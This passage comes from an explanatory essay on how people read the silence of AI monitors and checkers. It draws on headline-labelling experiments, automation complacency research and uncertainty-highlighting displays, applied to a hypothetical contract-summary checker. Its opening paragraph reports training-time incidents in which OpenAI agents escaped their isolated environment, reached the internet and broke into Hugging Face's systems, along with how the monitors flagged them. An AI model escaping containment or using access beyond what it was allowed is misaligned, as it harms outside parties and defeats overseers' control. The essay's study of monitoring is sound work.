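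Reports from actual use are encouraging, but they cover cases in which the monitors raised an alert. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later expanded its monitors and ran them on the records of the incident. In this replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the live system flagged another model within 15 minutes after it reached the internet during training. But OpenAI expanded the monitors with the July incident in mind, and the September case is known because the system flagged it. To estimate how often the same monitors miss something, OpenAI would also need to examine runs in which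 they stayed silent.

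## How do people read the absence of a warning?

The manager will act on what she takes a monitor's silence to mean, however strong or weak it is as evidence. Psychologists have studied how people interpret missing warnings mainly by using news headlines on social media, where fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people see. A headline without a warning may have passed a check, or nobody may have checked it.

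### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people believe headlines without warnings more. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of marked headlines by about 0.03 and raised that of unmarked headlines by about 0.01. The increase was similar for true and false headlines. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5 per cent answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

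These effects were small, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook. In the second experiment, the warning was the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers explained the labels beforehand and told everyone that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines, so the second group knew that an unlabelled headline might be true or unchecked.

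| Share of headlines that people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a "FALSE" label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a "TRUE" label | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had labels, people became more willing to share the false headlines that had none. Labelling true headlines as well slightly reversed this effect. It also reduced the share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, from 38.3 to 16.0 per cent.

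The second group had good reason to trust unlabelled headlines more. Pennycook and colleagues show that anyone who follows Bayes' theorem would do the same. Only 4 of that group's 20 unlabelled headlines were false, so a missing label reduced the chance that a headline was false from 50 to 20 per cent. In the third group, 4 of the 8 unlabelled headlines were false, so a missing label was no evidence either way. The second group's inference misled them only about the 4 unlabelled headlines that were false, just as the checker's silence misleads the manager about the errors the checker misses.

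Warnings can still do more harm than good if they cover too few of the false items. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that this happens when fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines. The average effects in their first experiment suggest a threshold nearer a quarter, since a fall of 0.03 on the labelled quarter of headlines roughly balances a rise of 0.01 on the rest. The contract checker catches 80 per cent of false statements, so its flags should help overall. But it catches no omissions, and each time it flags a false statement, the manager may become a little more confident that an unflagged summary is also complete.

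Later research provides stronger evidence for the benefit of warnings than for their side effect on unmarked items. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that warnings reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. The side effect is small enough that a fairly large experiment could miss it. In one with about 2,400 people, tags on some false headlines made no measurable difference to belief in the untagged ones. The estimated increases were 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and colleagues had found, but the margins of error were about 0.1. The result is therefore compatible with either an implied truth effect of the original size or no effect.

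How people read a missing label also depends on what they believe about the other items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Likewise, a manager who has never seen the checker flag anything may give no thought to a missing flag, while one who sees several flags a week may start to treat unflagged summaries as approved.

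### Compliance and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it doesn't. A manager who opens the contract after every flag but also reads clause 4 when there is no flag has high compliance and low reliance. A colleague who ignores the flags and never opens a contract has low compliance, but she behaves as if she relied on the alarm completely.

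False alarms mainly reduce compliance. In the lawyers' sample, 95 of the 135 flags were false alarms, so a manager who follows up every flag will usually find nothing wrong. If she gets tired of this and opens the contract for only half the flags, chosen at random, she will overlook about 20 of the 40 errors that the checker flagged. Together with the 10 errors it missed, she will accept about 30 wrong summaries instead of 10.

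Misses should reduce her reliance in the same way, but only once she finds out about them. Following up on flags reveals false alarms but not misses, so her daily experience will give her little reason to rely less on the checker's silence.

She may also draw the wrong conclusion from the false alarms she sees. Many false alarms make a checker look unreliable, so she may stop trusting its silence as well as its warnings. But if the false alarms come from a low threshold, the checker's silence may be better evidence than the silence of a program that warns less often.

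People tend to check automation less once it has proved dependable. This problem is usually called automation complacency, which Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) describe in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* as deferring to faulty recommendations. They contrast it with algorithm aversion, in which people reject superior automated advice after seeing minor errors.

Even a careful person might become complacent, because checking unflagged outputs often turns up nothing. If 1.2 per cent of unflagged summaries are wrong and the manager reads the contracts behind 20 of them, she has about a 79 per cent chance of finding no errors. Even after 100, the chance is still about 31 per cent. The better the checker is, the more this reading will seem like a waste of time. If she stops and the checker then crashes, she will have given up the one habit that could have revealed the crash.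 The control-room operators in the 2003 blackout were in a similar position when they saw no reason to go through their screens one by one.

### Highlighted passages in AI text

The contract checker puts one warning beside a whole summary. Some newer displays instead mark the passages that a model may have got wrong, which saves the reader from checking everything but leaves most of the text unmarked.

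*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that a reader who sees some passages highlighted may reasonably infer that the rest have passed a check, when nothing has checked them. The danger is greatest with methods that have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers agree. Suppose the summariser writes in all ten attempts that cancellation is free, but gives three different delivery dates. The display highlights the date and leaves the sentence about cancellation unmarked. A manager with time to check one thing will look up the date, even if the claim about cancellation is the error that would cost the company money. *SpanUQ* did not measure how readers behave, but the headline experiments make its warning plausible.

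Marks can also be such weak evidence of error that their absence means little. *HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that supported their answers. The highlights helped people recognise right answers but also led them to accept wrong ones. As a possible remedy, a second model rated its confidence in each highlight. It gave a low rating to 13.8 per cent of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0 per cent of those in right ones. If a display marked only the low-rated highlights, an unmarked one would have a likelihood ratio of 94.0 to 86.2, or about 1.09, in favour of a right answer. For an answer with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, one unmarked highlight would lower that chance only to about 4.6 per cent, so a reader who took the missing mark as approval would be giving it far too much weight.

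People do respond to such displays, though it is less clear that they make better decisions. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants saw an AI answer on its own and then with factuality scores, shown in six different designs. They rated the model as more trustworthy with every design than without one. Participants who had thought the answer inaccurate came to trust it more, while those who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. Some of this shift may be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase by its score. That design also avoids the problem of unmarked text, because readers can tell that a phrase without a colour has not received a score.

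More trust is an improvement only if people place it in the right answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's actual accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Someone who learns that a group of answers is 90 per cent reliable still can't tell which tenth is wrong. The paper also describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources, or inconsistencies in the answer, made them rely less on wrong ones. This fits the account of defeaters, since an inconsistency is a reason to doubt a specific claim, whereas a confidence score applies equally to every answer that receives it.

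In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by asking twelve people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written biographies and in explanations of historical events and scientific topics. Both very precise details and vague passages made the participants suspicious. When they knew little about a subject, they often doubted the whole text and could not point to particular claims. Some of their doubts were about whether two statements were consistent. One participant noticed that a text said something was observed in 1054 and later said it was first detected in 1968. A display that scores one phrase at a time may leave both dates unmarked, because either could be right on its own.

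Mei and colleagues then built a system that groups doubtful passages into items to inspect, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this system and ordinary confidence marks to check AI answers with a limited budget for verification. With the new system, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. The sample was small. Both versions also marked doubtful passages, so the experiment can't show how people would treat the same text without marks.

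### Four meanings of a blank screen

When the manager accepts a summary because she sees no warning, her deference to the checker may be uninformed, informed or misinformed. It is uninformed if she has no idea what the checker tests or whether it ran. It is informed if she knows that the checker tests cancellation clauses, how often it misses errors in them, and that it has finished checking this summary. It is misinformed if she believes something false about the checker, such as that a summary without a flag has been fully verified.

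If the summary is right, the manager does the same thing in each case. Karnatak and colleagues therefore object to judging reliance only by whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. A user may accept a right output because she has looked at the evidence, or because something about the interface encouraged her to. Explaining the checker would help an uninformed manager, but it may not be enough for a misinformed one. In the headline experiment, 38.3 per cent of the second group thought unlabelled headlines had been verified, although the researchers had just explained that some were unchecked. The screen also has to look different when no check has taken place.

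At least four situations can produce a screen with no warning, and each supports a different conclusion. The figures below use the lawyers' rates.

| Situation | Possible message | What the manager can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | "Compared with the contract: no contradiction found" | The chance of a false statement is 1.2%, down from 5% |
| Not checked | "Waiting for check" | The chance is still 5%, but may fall if she waits |
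| Outside the monitor's coverage | "Not checked for missing terms" | The chance that an important term is missing is still about 3% |
| Monitor unavailable | "Checker down since 09:10: read key clauses yourself" | The chance of a false statement is still 5%, and she should reconsider summaries she has accepted since 09:10 |

Telling these situations apart helps her decide where to look. Suppose the checker examines only 700 of 1,000 summaries, and the other 300 reach her unchecked. About 905 summaries will have no flag, and 22 of these will be wrong, including 15 of the unchecked ones. If she has time to read 300 contracts and the screen shows which summaries are unchecked, she can find all 15 of those errors. If all 905 look the same and she chooses 300 at random, she will find about 7 errors.

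The best evidence for such labels comes from the third group in the headline experiment, where marking the verified headlines kept people from overrating the rest. Karnatak and colleagues also argue on principle that a system should show whether an output is well grounded, uncertain, outside its reliable scope or in need of verification, and explain what the user should do about a limitation. They consider a generic disclaimer insufficient.

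General warnings can also reduce belief in accurate information, which is another reason to be specific. In the experiment with about 2,400 people, a general message about misleading articles lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 on the four-point scale, and in true ones by 0.12. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a similar result from Hoes and colleagues, who tested three ways of countering misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. A permanent notice that AI summaries may contain errors could likewise make the manager doubt good summaries without helping her find the bad ones.

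Labelling checked items can also make people doubt unchecked ones. In the headline experiment, people were less willing to share unlabelled true headlines when other true headlines had a "TRUE" label (35.2 per cent, against 40.9 per cent with no labels). At the company, readers might likewise trust a good summary less while it awaits its check, although the delay is no evidence against it. The label's wording also matters. "No contradiction found" describes what the checker did, whereas "correct" would be false for 1.2 per cent of the summaries that received it.

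But clearer wording may not be enough to change how people respond. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) compared ways of showing where a piece of media came from and whether it had been edited. Some designs named the status in words, while others only changed the colour of an icon. The researchers found no significant difference between the designs in trust or in how accurately people judged the media, and the difference in comprehension was borderline. Participants still asked for plainer descriptions, such as "uses elements from several sources" instead of "combined media".

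The number of messages can also be a problem. If each summary has 20 sentences and the screen shows a status beside every one, the manager will see 20,000 marks in 1,000 summaries, of which only 50 are wrong. She will probably stop looking at the marks, and may then overlook the few that require action. One short "checked" mark for each summary would be less overwhelming, provided that the checker produces it only after finishing, so that no mark appears if the checker crashes. But people may not notice when a familiar mark disappears, so it makes sense to show a separate, prominent message when the checker is unavailable. It also makes sense to state what the checker never covers once, where the manager decides whether to rely on it.
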